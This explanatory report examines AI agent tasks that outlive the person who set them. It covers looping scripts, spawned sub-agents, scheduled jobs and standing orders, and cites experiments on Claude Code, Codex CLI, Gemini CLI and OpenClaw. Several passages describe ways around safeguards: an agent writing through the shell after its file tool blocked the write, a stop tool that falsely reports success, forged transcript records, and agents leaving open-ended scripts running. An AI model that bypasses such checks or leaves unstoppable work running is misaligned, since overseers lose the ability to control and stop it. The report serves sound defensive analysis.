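# Delegated AI tasks and standing instructions that outlive their principal

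## What it means for a task to outlive the one who set it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that the text it produces can run a program, fill in a form, send a message or spend money. People delegate by describing a task, which the agent carries out over minutes or hours with little further help. Many such tasks end with the conversation, but others leave behind something that can continue to have effects, such as a program still running, a second agent that the first one started, a timer that starts a new agent each day, or a written instruction that every later agent loads. This raises the practical question of who has authority over these leftovers once the person who asked for the work has gone. It also raises the theoretical question of whether a goal can persist when no agent does. The answer bears on arguments about catastrophic AI risk, many of which assume systems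 that pursue goals over long periods.

In a hypothetical case, a buyer at a manufacturing firm tells an agent to check a supplier's price for a part every morning and to order 100 units when the price falls below $40. Some months later the buyer leaves the firm.

### Model, harness, session, instance, principal

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and software picks the next words from those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the model as a function p_θ(y | x), where x is the prompt, y the continuation and θ the numbers that training has fixed. The function is stateless, so every call starts from scratch, with only the text in the context window to work from. The context window is the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once. A window of 128,000 tokens, at about four characters per token, is too small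 for a very long book of some 500,000 words, which comes to about 670,000 tokens. An agent that works for several days will also produce more text than the window holds, so whatever it needs later has to be stored outside the model.

The model's computation ends when a call returns its text. For the price check to happen at eight o'clock, something other than the model must start a call then and put the buyer's order into the prompt.

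The harness, the ordinary software around the model, usually gives it tools, starts it and stops it. If a buyer asks for a supplier's price, the harness sends the message to the model, which returns a request to open the supplier's page. The harness opens the page, adds the price to the text and calls the model again. It repeats this process until the model replies without making another request. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, that the model should therefore never be studied alone. They write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment in which actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates.

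An *instance* is one run of a language model on one context, and it ends when that run ends. Philosophers of mind use the word in a more contested way. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews rival answers to the question of which part of an AI system would be the individual, if any part were. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate, partly because it does not change over time as an instance does during a conversation. Hardware is also a poor candidate because no single machine corresponds neatly to one conversation. The remaining candidates are the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on a single conversation wherever the computing happens, and Chalmers's own proposal, a thread of such instances that take over the conversation from one another. A report on delegated tasks can leave this question open, but it must distinguish the instance from the model, because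 the model remains unchanged and available for the next call after an instance ends.

Developers use the word *session* in two ways. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes how the company runs long tasks, a session is an append-only log of everything that has happened, stored outside the harness. When a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last recorded event. (In an earlier design, Anthropic kept the session, harness and working files in one container, so the session was lost when the container failed.) In everyday use, a session is also the open program in front of the user, which ends when the user closes the window. Both uses are reasonable, but they differ on when a session is over. Closing the window ends the instance, though the log often remains and a new instance can pick it up.

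A *principal* is the party on whose behalf a task is done. Anthropic uses the word for three parties its models answer to: the company itself, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users. Zhu and Cai use it for the delegator, who supplies the objective and the legitimate authority. They distinguish the delegator from the human operator who approves or monitors actions on the delegator's behalf, and from the people the actions affect. In the price case, the buyer is the principal, a colleague who signs off large purchases is an operator, and the supplier is an affected party. If the agent hands the price check to a second agent, the first agent becomes the second's immediate principal, but any authority either has still comes from the buyer, and ultimately from the firm whose money it is.

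### How the originator can stop

Suppose first that only the instance ends. The buyer gives the order in a conversation that lasts perhaps ten minutes, and the first price check is due the next day, so something must survive the instance for the agent to do what the buyer asked. Developers offer this as a feature. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a manual page for its coding agent Claude Code, directs users who need a schedule to survive any one session to cloud and desktop services built for that. A *surviving task* is a delegated task that can still act after the instance that set it up has ended. Most surviving tasks are deliberate, though an agent can also start a program for its own convenience and finish without stopping it.

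The user can also stop attending to the task. The buyer moves on to other work, the morning summaries pile up unread, and after a few weeks the buyer has forgotten the arrangement. The buyer still has every right to the order and could cancel it at any time. No event marks this ending, and from outside, a user who has forgotten looks the same as a satisfied one who sees no need to intervene. Designers can only guess when a user has forgotten, for instance by setting a time limit. Claude Code deletes a recurring in-session task seven days after its creation, following one last run. Anthropic explains that the limit "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Attention is also a matter of degree. A buyer who sleeps while the check runs or only skims a weekly report is still attending, but somewhere beyond that the line gets hard to draw.

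An order can also outlast the buyer's right to give it. The buyer may resign, die or withdraw the order, or a manager may move purchasing to another team. These events usually leave a record, which makes them easier to act on than forgetting. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced tools for finding, reviewing, blocking and deleting agents whose creators have left the organisation, with a tool for assigning a new owner to follow that October. According to Microsoft, the new owner gets full rights to edit and delete the agent, plus the files the previous owner uploaded, while the previous owner loses all access. The existence of these tools implies that an agent remains after its creator leaves. Withdrawing an order can also fail to stop it. If the buyer opens a new conversation and tells the agent to stop buying, a fresh instance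 with no record of the arrangement may agree, while the process that places the orders continues the next morning.

A surviving task is *orphaned* when its user no longer attends to it or no longer has the right to order it. Users mostly want a task to continue after the AI instance running it ends, but they seldom plan for it to continue after either of these happens. However, a firm may well want a buyer's price check to continue after the buyer leaves. Someone then has to take it over, and the task is no longer orphaned once it has a new, attentive owner.

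Administrators use the similar term "orphaned agent" for something else. *Orphaned Agent Detection and Remediation*, an unofficial framework for managing agents on Microsoft's platforms, applies it to an agent with no assigned owner, one whose owner or sponsor has left, one whose maker has a disabled account, one whose environment has been deleted, and one that has been inactive for too long. The last is a *dormant agent*, which is still enabled and keeps its access but has not run for a long time. The price check that the buyer has forgotten is orphaned even though it meets none of these conditions. It runs every morning, and its owner is a current employee with a working account.

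A task can also become an orphan without straying from its instructions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 taxonomy of failures between people and agents, has a category called "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions granted for one purpose gradually spread to broader activities because they stay available after the original conditions have changed and nobody has renewed, narrowed or returned them. The category holds 44 of the taxonomy's 695 items, but that share does not measure how often deployed agents fail this way. The price check could keep its permissions after conditions have changed without extending them to broader activities. It may go on buying exactly what the buyer specified, at the specified price, for a firm that has stopped making the product.

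### Four carriers for the same order

Something has to carry the buyer's order from one morning to the next, and an agent has at least four ways to arrange that.

The simplest way to keep a task running is a looping script. The agent writes a short program and starts it as a *background process*, which means the agent doesn't wait for it to finish. The program fetches the supplier's page, extracts the price, submits an order if the price is below 40, sleeps for a day and begins again. No language model takes part after the first conversation. If the supplier redesigns its page, the script will probably fail in the same way every day until somebody stops it.

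The first instance can instead start a second one and give it the order as a task. This *spawned agent* has its own context and a harness that can wait between checks, so it can outlast the instance that started it. It may cope with a redesigned page or misread it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across organisational boundaries, describes a case in which a supervisor agent is gone but its sub-agents keep running, unseen and ungoverned. The analysis attributes this to gaps in how a deployment manages its agents' identities and lifecycles, and proposes that interrupting the parent should also interrupt its children.

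A *scheduled job* is a stored instruction and a timer that starts a program or a new instance at set times. In Anthropic's cloud version, each run normally opens a new session with the saved prompt on machines the company manages, whether or not the user's laptop is on. Over a year, 365 instances would carry out the buyer's order. Each might last a few minutes, and none would ever have exchanged a word with the buyer. The job belongs to one person's account, and its actions through connected services appear as that person's own.

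The fourth carrier is a *standing order*, a written instruction that gives an agent continuing authority over a kind of work, with no fixed last run. OpenClaw's *Standing orders*, from the documentation for a system that runs autonomous agents, calls this "permanent operating authority". The software loads the order from a text file at the start of every session. The buyer's standing order might put the agent in charge of purchasing the part, with a $40 threshold and an instruction to ask when anything looks unusual, which is already broader than the original request. The file states what the agent may do but not when, so OpenClaw tells users to add a timer or another trigger, warning that "standing orders without triggers become suggestions". A standing order for the price check would therefore come with a scheduled job.

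The table sets the four carriers against the three endings. It gives the usual outcome when nobody steps in; particular products differ.

| Carrier | The instance ends | The user stops attending | The user loses the right to give the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping script | Continues if the process does not depend on the session and the machine stays on | Continues | Continues while its login to the supplier works |
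| Spawned agent | Continues if no stop signal reaches it | Continues until its own run ends | Continues until its run ends or someone cuts its access |
| Scheduled job | A cloud job starts a new instance at the next set time; an in-session job stops | Continues until any expiry date | Depends on whether the job runs under the departed user's account |
| Standing order | The text stays in its file and the next instance loads it | Still applies at every trigger | Still applies until someone edits the file |

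The column for inattention is nearly uniform because no carrier can detect that a user has lost interest, so only an expiry date set in advance makes a difference. The column for loss of the right varies much more, depending on the accounts each carrier relies on. An Anthropic cloud job goes on hold while its owner's subscription is paused, and it turns off after 72 hours without a working connection to GitHub, the code-hosting service it copies files from. A script that runs on a shared server with a supplier login the whole purchasing team knows does not depend on the buyer in this way.

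### Six kinds of persistence

People often call such an agent "persistent" or "long-running". Zhu and Cai object that the label covers six different things, and their list shows which of them a task needs to outlive whoever set it.

*Interaction persistence* keeps the state of a conversation from one turn to the next, so that when the buyer says "make it 150", the agent changes the right order. *Task persistence* lets work pause, resume or continue without the user present. *Episodic memory* stores observations across encounters, such as a note that this supplier tends to cut prices at the end of a quarter. The review's own example is Generative Agents, a simulated town where 25 agents kept records of what they had seen and used them to plan their days. *Skill persistence* preserves working procedures, such as the growing library of code kept by Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. *Environmental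 persistence* means the world stays changed, or goes on changing, outside the agent's view, so the 100 units arrive whether or not any instance is running. *Authority persistence* retains credentials or permission to act after the original interaction.

Surviving tasks mainly involve task persistence and authority persistence. Environmental persistence makes this possible, since running scripts, stored timers and saved files remain on a computer after the instance has gone. A task can survive without persistent conversation, skill or memory, although a lack of memory can be expensive. If the price stays at $38 for a week, seven new instances may each place an order, buying 700 units for $26,600 in total, unless the stored instruction requires each one to check past purchases first. The buyer, who said "falls below", may have meant one order per drop.

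Zhu and Cai offer the list as a way of thinking, drawn from a selective reading of work published up to 31 August 2026, and do not use it to measure anything. They judge that public results are substantially stronger for agents that complete bounded tasks than for agents that manage obligations over weeks or months, and orphaned tasks arise from these longer obligations. They also insist that none of their examples of persistence by itself grants legitimate recurring authority. They treat durable permission as a different kind of risk from durable memory, because an agent that repeatedly changes live systems may run into new policies, expired assumptions or people whom nobody considered at the start.

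Either a task or the authority behind it can outlast the other. If the firm closes the buyer's supplier account but forgets the scheduled job, an instance starts each morning, fails to log in and ends. If the firm deletes the job but leaves the account open, nothing happens until some other program or person uses the login. The troublesome case is a job that still runs with a login that still works. "Authority" is an ambiguous word for what remains in that case, because the login gives only the technical power to place orders. The supplier's website will accept it while the password is valid, even after the firm has ended the buyer's right to use it.

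## Background processes and spawned agents left running

In the price case, the looping script is the simplest thing that can keep using a working login. The operating system, which starts programs and shares the machine among them, keeps the script running. Its rules for this are decades older than AI agents, and by default they let a program keep running after whatever started it has stopped.

### What happens when a parent program exits

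On Linux and macOS, every running program is a *process* with its own number, the process ID. A process can start others, which become its children. Each child runs under the parent's user account and receives its open files and a copy of its environment variables, short text settings that often include passwords and access keys. After that, parent and child run independently.

Suppose the parent exits while a child is still running. The following happens:

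1. The kernel, the core of the operating system, frees the parent's memory and closes its files.
2. The kernel gives the child a new parent. This is usually process 1, the first process to start on the machine, which Unix users call *init*. On Linux, another ancestor can register to receive such children instead.
3. The child carries on from where it was. Normally it gets no signal, and nothing in its memory changes.
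4. When the child eventually ends, its new parent collects its exit status, a number showing whether it succeeded, and the kernel deletes its entry from the process table.

On Unix-like systems, a child process that outlives its parent is called an orphan process, and init adopts it. An ended process stays in the process table until a parent collects its status, so init takes over that job, but it doesn't check whether the program is still useful to anybody. Windows doesn't assign the child a new parent, but the child keeps running there too. Someone may still be attending to an orphan process's task. For example, a buyer may read a script's log every morning long after the process that started the script has ended.

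The child therefore keeps running until it finishes its work, crashes, or is ended by a signal from another process, such as SIGTERM or SIGKILL. SIGTERM ends a program unless the program has code to handle it, while SIGKILL cannot be blocked. Closing a terminal window sends a hangup signal that ends most programs attached to it. To keep a long download running after the window closes, people start it with `nohup`, which makes the program ignore the hangup signal, or with `setsid`, which detaches it from the terminal.

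Shutting down a machine ends every process on it, and only those listed in its start-up settings will come back. On Linux, processes also end with their container, an isolated environment where programs run as if they had a machine to themselves. When the container's first process ends, the kernel kills all the others. A left-over script can therefore keep running until its machine or container shuts down, which might take a few days on a laptop and many months on a server.

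### How a stop can miss the program

Most coding agents have a shell tool, which passes commands to a shell, the program that interprets them. If the buyer's agent writes the price script and starts it in the background, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts the script, and the script starts `sleep`, a program that waits a day before the next check. The harness gives the task an id and stores the shell's process number so that it can refer to the task later. That shell is a wrapper that only launches the script and perhaps saves its output.

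When the model later asks the harness to stop the task, the harness may send SIGTERM to the process ID it stored, which is the wrapper's. The wrapper ends, but init adopts the script, which keeps checking prices. Because the harness has no record of the script's process, it can report success and delete the task from its list. A later instance that asks the harness for running tasks will see none.

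Programmers have long had ways to avoid this. They can put the wrapper and its descendants into one process group and signal the whole group, although a program can leave its group by using `setsid`. A container is more reliable because a program inside can't normally leave it. The kernel also reuses process numbers, so a harness that acts on a week-old number may stop an unrelated program.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that developers run from a command line: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, and the title refers to their argument that whatever a model outputs runs, by default, with the full authority of the user's account. They looked in agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, and judged 65 missing and only 11 present with essentially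 the same behaviour.

Most of those verdicts rest on documentation and design, but 13 experiments tested 25 of the mechanisms on the running products. Of the results, 16 matched the analysis, 7 made it more precise and 2 changed the verdict. The researchers picked mechanisms they couldn't judge from documentation, so the 25 are not a random sample.

Each run began in a fresh container with no route to the internet, and a local relay connected all three products to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. The products ran in headless mode, without their interactive interface. The researchers pinned the software versions and tested the default, edits, and bypass permission modes separately. Bypass mode skips the usual approvals. They judged results by inspecting the container, because a tool's output may be wrong.

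Some runs replaced the model with a script that issued the tool calls. These runs test whether the harness blocks an action that a model might request, but not how often a model would request it. In other runs, usually five per condition, the real model chose its own actions.

One experiment tested whether, when two programs edited the same file, the later write would erase the earlier one. In scripted runs it did, except when Claude Code's file-writing tool blocked overwriting a version it had not read. With the real model, the earlier edit survived in all 99 valid runs because the model reread the file or added to the end of it, which made up for protection the harness mostly lacked. A left-over script takes these precautions only if its author programmed it to.

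The stop experiment gave a different result for each product, and the same result in all five runs of each:

| Product | Can it stop a background task by id? | What happened to the process |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Its stop tool reports success and removes the task from the list | Kept running, with init as its new parent |
| Codex CLI | Yes | Ended, because the tool sends Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session |
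| Gemini CLI | It lists background processes but has no stop tool | The listed id belongs to a wrapper shell |

Claude Code's result is the plainest case of the wrapper problem, and the tool also falsely reports success. Codex CLI does better because Ctrl-C in a terminal goes to every program in the foreground group, so it can reach the working program as well as the shell around it. In Gemini CLI, the model could still send a signal through the shell, but if it uses the listed process number, the signal reaches the wrapper.

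Because five runs is a small sample, Li and colleagues report only that they saw no exception. If an event happens in all n of n runs, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is n/(n + 1.96²) under the Wilson method, a standard way of calculating such ranges. For five runs, this is about 0.57. Whether a process survives a given stop command varies less than a model's choices do, so five identical results are more persuasive here than they would be for a question about what models tend to do. The results apply to Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, and any update could change them. The researchers notified the vendors.

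Resuming a saved session can also restore a scheduled task. In these tests, a task stored in a Claude Code session survived when the session was resumed, but it did not fire in headless mode, so the tests did not establish that a restored task would run again. The permission mode did not carry over, so a restored task would presumably run under whichever mode the user chose for the new session. Li and colleagues propose that a resumed session should ask the user again about any schedule it restores.

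### What a left-over program can still reach

The price script keeps running under the buyer's account on the machine, with the supplier password it received at the start. Deleting the password from a settings file won't remove the copy in the running process. Changing the password works better, because the supplier can then refuse the old one.

Whether the harness still restricts the script depends on where the restriction is enforced. Codex CLI's default and edits modes use a kernel sandbox, which limits the process and normally everything it starts. Other checks apply only to a particular tool. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in bypass mode, but a shell command could write there. In all five real-model runs, the model wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had blocked it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI also check which host their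 web-fetching tools contact, but not which host a shell command contacts. If the buyer's agent launches the price script through the shell, the fetch tool's check doesn't cover the script's requests to the supplier.

Some products have a second model review an action before it runs. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code's monitor and Codex CLI's reviewer by giving them malformed replies, errors or no reply. In all ten combinations, the product blocked the action after one to three minutes of retries. With a working model as reviewer, Codex CLI approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and Claude Code approved 14 of 15. These reviewers judge tool calls, and a running script makes none. Once a reviewer approves the command that starts the price script, the script's purchases don't pass through the harness. A spawned agent needs a tool call for each new action, so its harness can keep checking it.

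However, a spawned agent starts with as much authority as its parent. In the experiments, a spawned agent, which the products call a sub-agent, could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. This held in all 45 runs, five for each of the nine combinations of product and permission mode. The buyer's agent might start a sub-agent only to read prices, but the sub-agent's permissions would be no narrower than its parent's unless somebody narrowed them separately.

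A program running under the same account can also affect later sessions. On all three products, text an agent wrote to a memory file appeared in the model's input at the next session. Deleting the file still left a copy of the text in the session transcript. Web content an agent fetched also stayed in the transcript in all 15 runs.

When the researchers put a forged record into a saved transcript, each of the three products loaded it as a user message on resume in all eight runs. Records in the wrong format had no effect. In bypass mode, each product could also rewrite its own settings file. The researchers planted these changes themselves, without using leftover processes. But an unconfined, forgotten script has the same access to the user's files, so it could in principle change what every later instance reads. A process could also read the environment variables of other processes under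 the same user, including their access keys.

### Four attempts to make agents loop

The experiments above show what a harness permits, while *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what agents did when people asked them for open-ended work. In February 2026, the team ran six agents on OpenClaw, each on its own always-on virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, scheduled jobs and unrestricted shell access, and could use the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with them and trying to make them fail. Case study 4 concerns Ash and Flux, two agents with the same owner that both ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

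The case began with a false alarm. The two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner took Flux down in a panic. But a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop, with a non-owner making four attempts, all through Discord.

The first request was to check the file system for recent changes and keep checking until nothing had changed. The agent, Ash, applied this stopping condition sensibly. It found one modified file, kept checking at increasing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and stopped.

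The second request had no natural end. The person asked Ash to write the time of its last check to HEARTBEAT.md and monitor that file for staleness, so each check would change the file being checked. Ash started two background shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, rather than looping itself, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be "Hard to manage/kill later", but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

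The script left running was adding timestamps to HEARTBEAT.md, which contains a checklist for an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and prompts it to follow that checklist. The timestamps were harmless, but the script was adding them to text that the agent would treat as instructions at every later check-in.

In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on recent projects. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy. Ash diagnosed the mistake correctly in its messages but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation.

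For the fourth attempt, the person told both agents to act as relays, each answering the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange, which was about how agents coordinate, grew into a joint project in which they designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a reusable skill. Flux also set up a scheduled job, with no end date, to poll for new messages from Ash.

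Accounts differ on how long this relay lasted. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reports that it lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and ran for over a week before the owner intervened. In the revised version on the project's website, Shapira and colleagues say it lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs. The revision omits the token count.

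The correction probably came from checking the raw records. On the project's home page, which gives the one-hour figure, Shapira reproduces an email in which Wendler proposes having Claude Code check the case studies against the logs. The Agents of Chaos *Suggestions* page collects corrections proposed through this kind of proofreading. The home page also dates the end of the study to 17 February, nine days after the relay began, so the original figure may rest on an assumption that a relay nobody had stopped was still running. That is a guess, but the revised account is more reliable. Summaries written from the first version still give the nine-day figure.

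The correction also changes who ended the relay. The first version has two agents running until a person notices, but in the revised version they shut down their own jobs within the hour, which makes the relay a weaker example of a runaway task. The correction does not affect the two shell scripts, which in both versions ran on the owner's server without a stopping condition.

A scheduled job is usually stored on disk, so it can survive a restart of the machine. The scripts would not survive one unless something had been set to start them again, so Shapira and colleagues overstate the scripts' persistence when they describe both the scripts and the jobs as permanent changes to the owner's infrastructure.

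The study shows that these failures can happen, but the researchers say they did not set out to estimate how often. They made each request once, and the unrestricted shell access was not OpenClaw's default. They also found that agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to, and mostly came back to people for detailed instructions. The scripts in the second attempt came from an open-ended request, and Ash chose the method. The evidence does not show agents arranging to keep running for purposes of their own.

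### Left-over scripts and left-over agents

The updater and monitor scripts could only repeat the steps Ash had written, and the price script is limited in the same way. If the supplier starts listing the price per box of ten, the script still compares the number with 40 and may never buy again. A person can work this out in advance by reading the script.

A spawned agent left running can respond to the change. It might notice that the page now lists boxes and recalculate. If the supplier discontinued the part, the agent might order a substitute, write to the supplier, or decide that the order no longer makes sense and stop. In the relay, this flexibility led Ash and Flux to a project nobody had asked for, but it also let them end the exchange, which neither shell script could do.

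A spawned agent is more likely than a simple script to stop at a sensible point, but its behaviour is harder to predict, and it can be fooled in ways a script can't. Li and colleagues tested whether false dates would change what an agent did in tasks such as renewing a certificate. A false date written in a note had no effect in 30 runs, because the model checked the clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. If the buyer tells a spawned agent to stop buying at the end of the year, when it stops depends on where it gets the date, whereas a script would normally read the machine's clock.

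The spawned agent also costs more to run than the daily script, because it uses paid tokens each time it checks, while the script uses almost no computing power. Li and colleagues found no token budget inside the agents they surveyed, although a provider or account holder may set a spending limit outside them. Token charges appear on a bill, which makes a forgotten agent somewhat easier to notice. A script that spends money only on the firm's purchases may show up only among those purchases.

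The agent could also combine a script with spawned agents by writing a loop that wakes once a day and starts a new model instance with the buyer's order as its prompt. The loop is as rigid as any script, but each instance it starts can adapt. Stopping one instance doesn't prevent the loop from starting another the next day.

Finding leftover processes and agents takes more than one kind of search. On Linux and macOS, a person can list running processes and look for old ones whose parent is init, though many legitimate system services look the same. A process that runs for a few seconds a day will usually be missing from the list. *Ring-0 by Default* sampled the process table repeatedly in its experiments and still missed one of fifteen short-lived helper processes. A spawned agent may not appear on the user's machine, because its model runs on a provider's computers and its harness may run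 there too.

### Whether cancelling the parent reaches the children

Cancelling a parent agent stops a child agent it spawned only if the cancellation also ends the loop in which the child's harness calls the model. Whether it does depends more on where that harness runs than on the model. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual products can differ.

| Where the child's harness runs | Someone interrupts the parent's work | The parent's program exits |
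|---|---|---|
| Inside the parent's harness, while the parent waits | The child usually ends | The child ends |
| Inside the parent's harness, in the background | The child often continues | The child ends |
| As a separate process on the same machine | The child continues unless the harness signals it | The child continues unless it shares a terminal, process group or container that ends too |
| As a session on a remote service | The child continues unless the harness sends a stop request | The child continues |

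The second row surprises people who expect the interrupt key to stop everything, because the harness may end only the model call in progress. In Python, a language often used to build agents, cancelling an asynchronous task also cancels a task it is waiting for directly, but not one it started in the background and isn't waiting for. Since version 3.11, programmers can start background tasks in a group that cancels them all when the parent task is cancelled. A harness developer has to choose that behaviour, and a user can't see from the outside whether they did.

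A cancellation that reaches a child agent may still not reach the programs the child started. Suppose the buyer's agent starts a child to watch the price, and the child starts the looping script. Ending the harness ends both agents, since nothing is left to call the model. But the script is an ordinary process, so init can adopt it and it can keep running. A complete stop has to end every process in the tree and prevent new ones, because an agent may start another while the harness is still working through its list. Li and colleagues say that agents still need, among other mechanisms, a task id that covers a process and all its descendants, and a stop signal that allows a grace period for cleanup.

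Li and colleagues surveyed the documentation and source code of Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and two open agent platforms, OpenHands and AutoGPT. All five support sub-agents at least partly, but none documents a way to suspend a live run. Resuming a session restores its text and doesn't continue the computation from where it stopped. A manager who finds the buyer's price agent still running, and doesn't know whether anyone needs it, therefore can't pause it for a week while asking around. The manager can either end it and hope to reconstruct it later, or let it keep buying.

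Some processes and agents are designed to keep running after their parent has gone. In the OpenClaw deployment that Shapira and colleagues studied, each agent was a long-running service. People sent it messages through Discord, but closing the chat window did not stop it. Check-ins continued on their timer, and scheduled jobs could run in sessions separate from the main conversation.

This suits a user who wants an assistant to answer email overnight, but a user who wants to stop the assistant must deal with each timer and background process or shut down the machine. When the owner of Ash and Flux thought they were in a loop, he took Flux down entirely. That was the quickest way to stop them, but Flux turned out to be doing nothing wrong.

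If cancelling a parent always ended its children, less forgotten work would be left running. But this would also stop work that people meant to leave running, such as an overnight test or a large download, and a dropped connection could destroy hours of it. The 2026 analysis of multi-agent risks discussed earlier proposes that interrupting a parent should interrupt its children. That is a reasonable default for children that exist only to help the parent finish its own task, but it would defeat the purpose of the price watch. The harness can't tell from the command alone which case applies, so the person or the first agent would have to specify when the work should end.

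An orphaned child also has no parent to receive its report. In the three command-line products, a sub-agent's final report normally goes back to the parent's model with a label identifying the sender. Claude Code and Gemini CLI handled forged labels safely, but in Codex CLI the model could not distinguish a forged sender line inside a report from the real one. If the parent has ended, a new instance may later find the report in a log without the context needed to judge it, such as who requested the work and whether anyone has since cancelled it.

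Stopping a spawned agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Li and colleagues found no mechanism that makes an agent's steps either all succeed or all fail, and some steps, such as sending an email, can't be reversed from inside the machine. If someone stops the price agent after it has ordered 100 units but before it has logged the purchase, the parts still arrive. The next instance, finding no purchase in the log, may order another 100.

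## Scheduled jobs that start a new agent at each run

The looping script keeps one program running between price checks. A scheduled job leaves only its stored instruction and timer between runs, and a separate program, the scheduler, starts a new agent at each scheduled time. Many schedulers use the notation of cron, the Unix timer program, in which `0 8 * * *` means 8 a.m. every day.

### One run from start to finish

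Hermes, an open-source agent from the AI developer Nous Research, makes a good example because its manual describes nearly every step. Suppose the buyer asks Hermes in a chat to check the supplier's price each morning. Hermes writes a job to a file, with the prompt, the schedule, the next run time and the chat that should get the report. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, Monday's run then goes as follows:

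1. Every 60 seconds the gateway, a long-running program that contains the scheduler, compares each job's next run time with the clock. It holds a lock while it does this, so that two passes can't start the same job twice.
2. The gateway checks that the job can work at all, for instance that it has a login for the model provider and for the chat service. If it doesn't, the gateway sends one alert and never calls the model.
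3. The gateway opens a session with no conversation history. Into it go the list of tools, the current time, any skills (written procedures) that the user attached, and the stored prompt. Instruction files from a project folder go in only if the job names that folder.
4. The harness calls the model, which asks for the supplier's page, reads the price and, if it is below $40, fills in the order form.
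5. The model writes a final reply. Hermes masks anything in it that looks like a password or access key, sends it to the buyer's chat and saves a copy on disk.
6. The gateway records the outcome and works out when the next run is due. Nothing calls the model again, so the instance has ended.

The stored prompt therefore has to make sense to an agent that hasn't seen the conversation. Nous Research gives "Check on that server issue" as an example of a bad prompt, because a new session has no information about which server is meant. "Keep an eye on that part for me" would fail for the same reason.

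The agent also has nobody to ask during a run. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes a rule that an isolated run, which starts in a fresh session, must end with the finished result and not a question or a plan. The rule is sensible, since an instance that asked a question at eight o'clock would have ended before the buyer answered. But an agent that can't tell whether the buyer would accept a substitute part has to guess or report a failure. A job's instructions can override the rule by asking the agent to reply with a question.

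Both products limit what a scheduled run can do to the schedule. By default, Hermes withholds its scheduling tool from scheduled runs so that scheduled jobs can't create more jobs. In OpenClaw, an isolated run with permission to clean up after itself can look up and remove its own job, but it can't touch any others.

### What Tuesday's run gets from Monday's

Suppose the price on Monday is $39.50, and the agent orders 100 units and reports the purchase. On Tuesday the price is $39.20. The table shows what happens to each item from Monday's run when the job runs on Tuesday, for a Hermes job with the default settings.

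| Monday's item | Where it is on Tuesday |
|---|---|
| The stored prompt | In the new context, word for word, unless somebody has edited the job |
| The supplier's page as the agent read it, and the model's reasoning | Not in the new context |
| The report to the buyer | On disk and in the buyer's chat, but not in the new context |
| A note the agent saved to a file | On disk; the new instance opens it only if something in its prompt or skills leads it there |
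| The order for 100 units | In the supplier's records; the new instance finds it only by opening the order history |
| The choice of model | Whatever model the settings name on Tuesday, unless the user fixed one for this job |
| The success of the run | In the scheduler's records, which are not part of the prompt |

With no sign of the earlier purchase, Tuesday's instance will probably buy another 100 units, as in the week of seven orders described earlier.

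Hermes has an option called continuity that puts the job's most recent output above the prompt. Nous Research recommends it for monitors that would otherwise report the same news every day. Because it includes only one output, Wednesday's instance can learn from it about a purchase made on Monday only if Tuesday's report mentions the purchase, for example with "Already ordered on Monday, no action" instead of just "No action". A dated purchase log that every run must read and update would be safer.

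OpenClaw lets the user choose how much history a job gets. An isolated job starts with an empty transcript and keeps only preferences, such as the user's choice of model. A job in a custom session builds on one transcript that all its runs share. A job bound to the current conversation reads the last part of that conversation and posts its result there. Jobs that a user creates in a chat are bound to that conversation by default, while jobs created from the command line are isolated, so the same instruction from the buyer can start an agent with some history or one with none.

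The row about the model also matters over several months, because a Hermes job with no fixed model follows the user's main setting. A prompt that the buyer tested on one model may later run on its successor without anyone changing the job.

### One-off jobs, recurring jobs and heartbeats

A one-off job is designed to end after it runs. Claude Code deletes a one-time reminder after it fires. OpenClaw normally deletes a one-off job after a successful run, but if the run succeeds and the required report doesn't arrive, it disables the job and keeps it for somebody to inspect.

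In Hermes, a recurring job runs until a person removes it, unless the user has set a number of repeats. An end date written only in the prompt doesn't stop the schedule. If the buyer's prompt says "until the end of December", the agents that start in January will presumably read the date and do nothing, but a new one will still start every morning.

The agent may suggest the schedule itself. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that when a user asks for much the same job several times, the agent offers to schedule it. It restates the task and the time in plain words, creates the job once the user agrees, runs it immediately as a test, and removes it if the test fails. After that one agreement, the job recurs with no end date by default.

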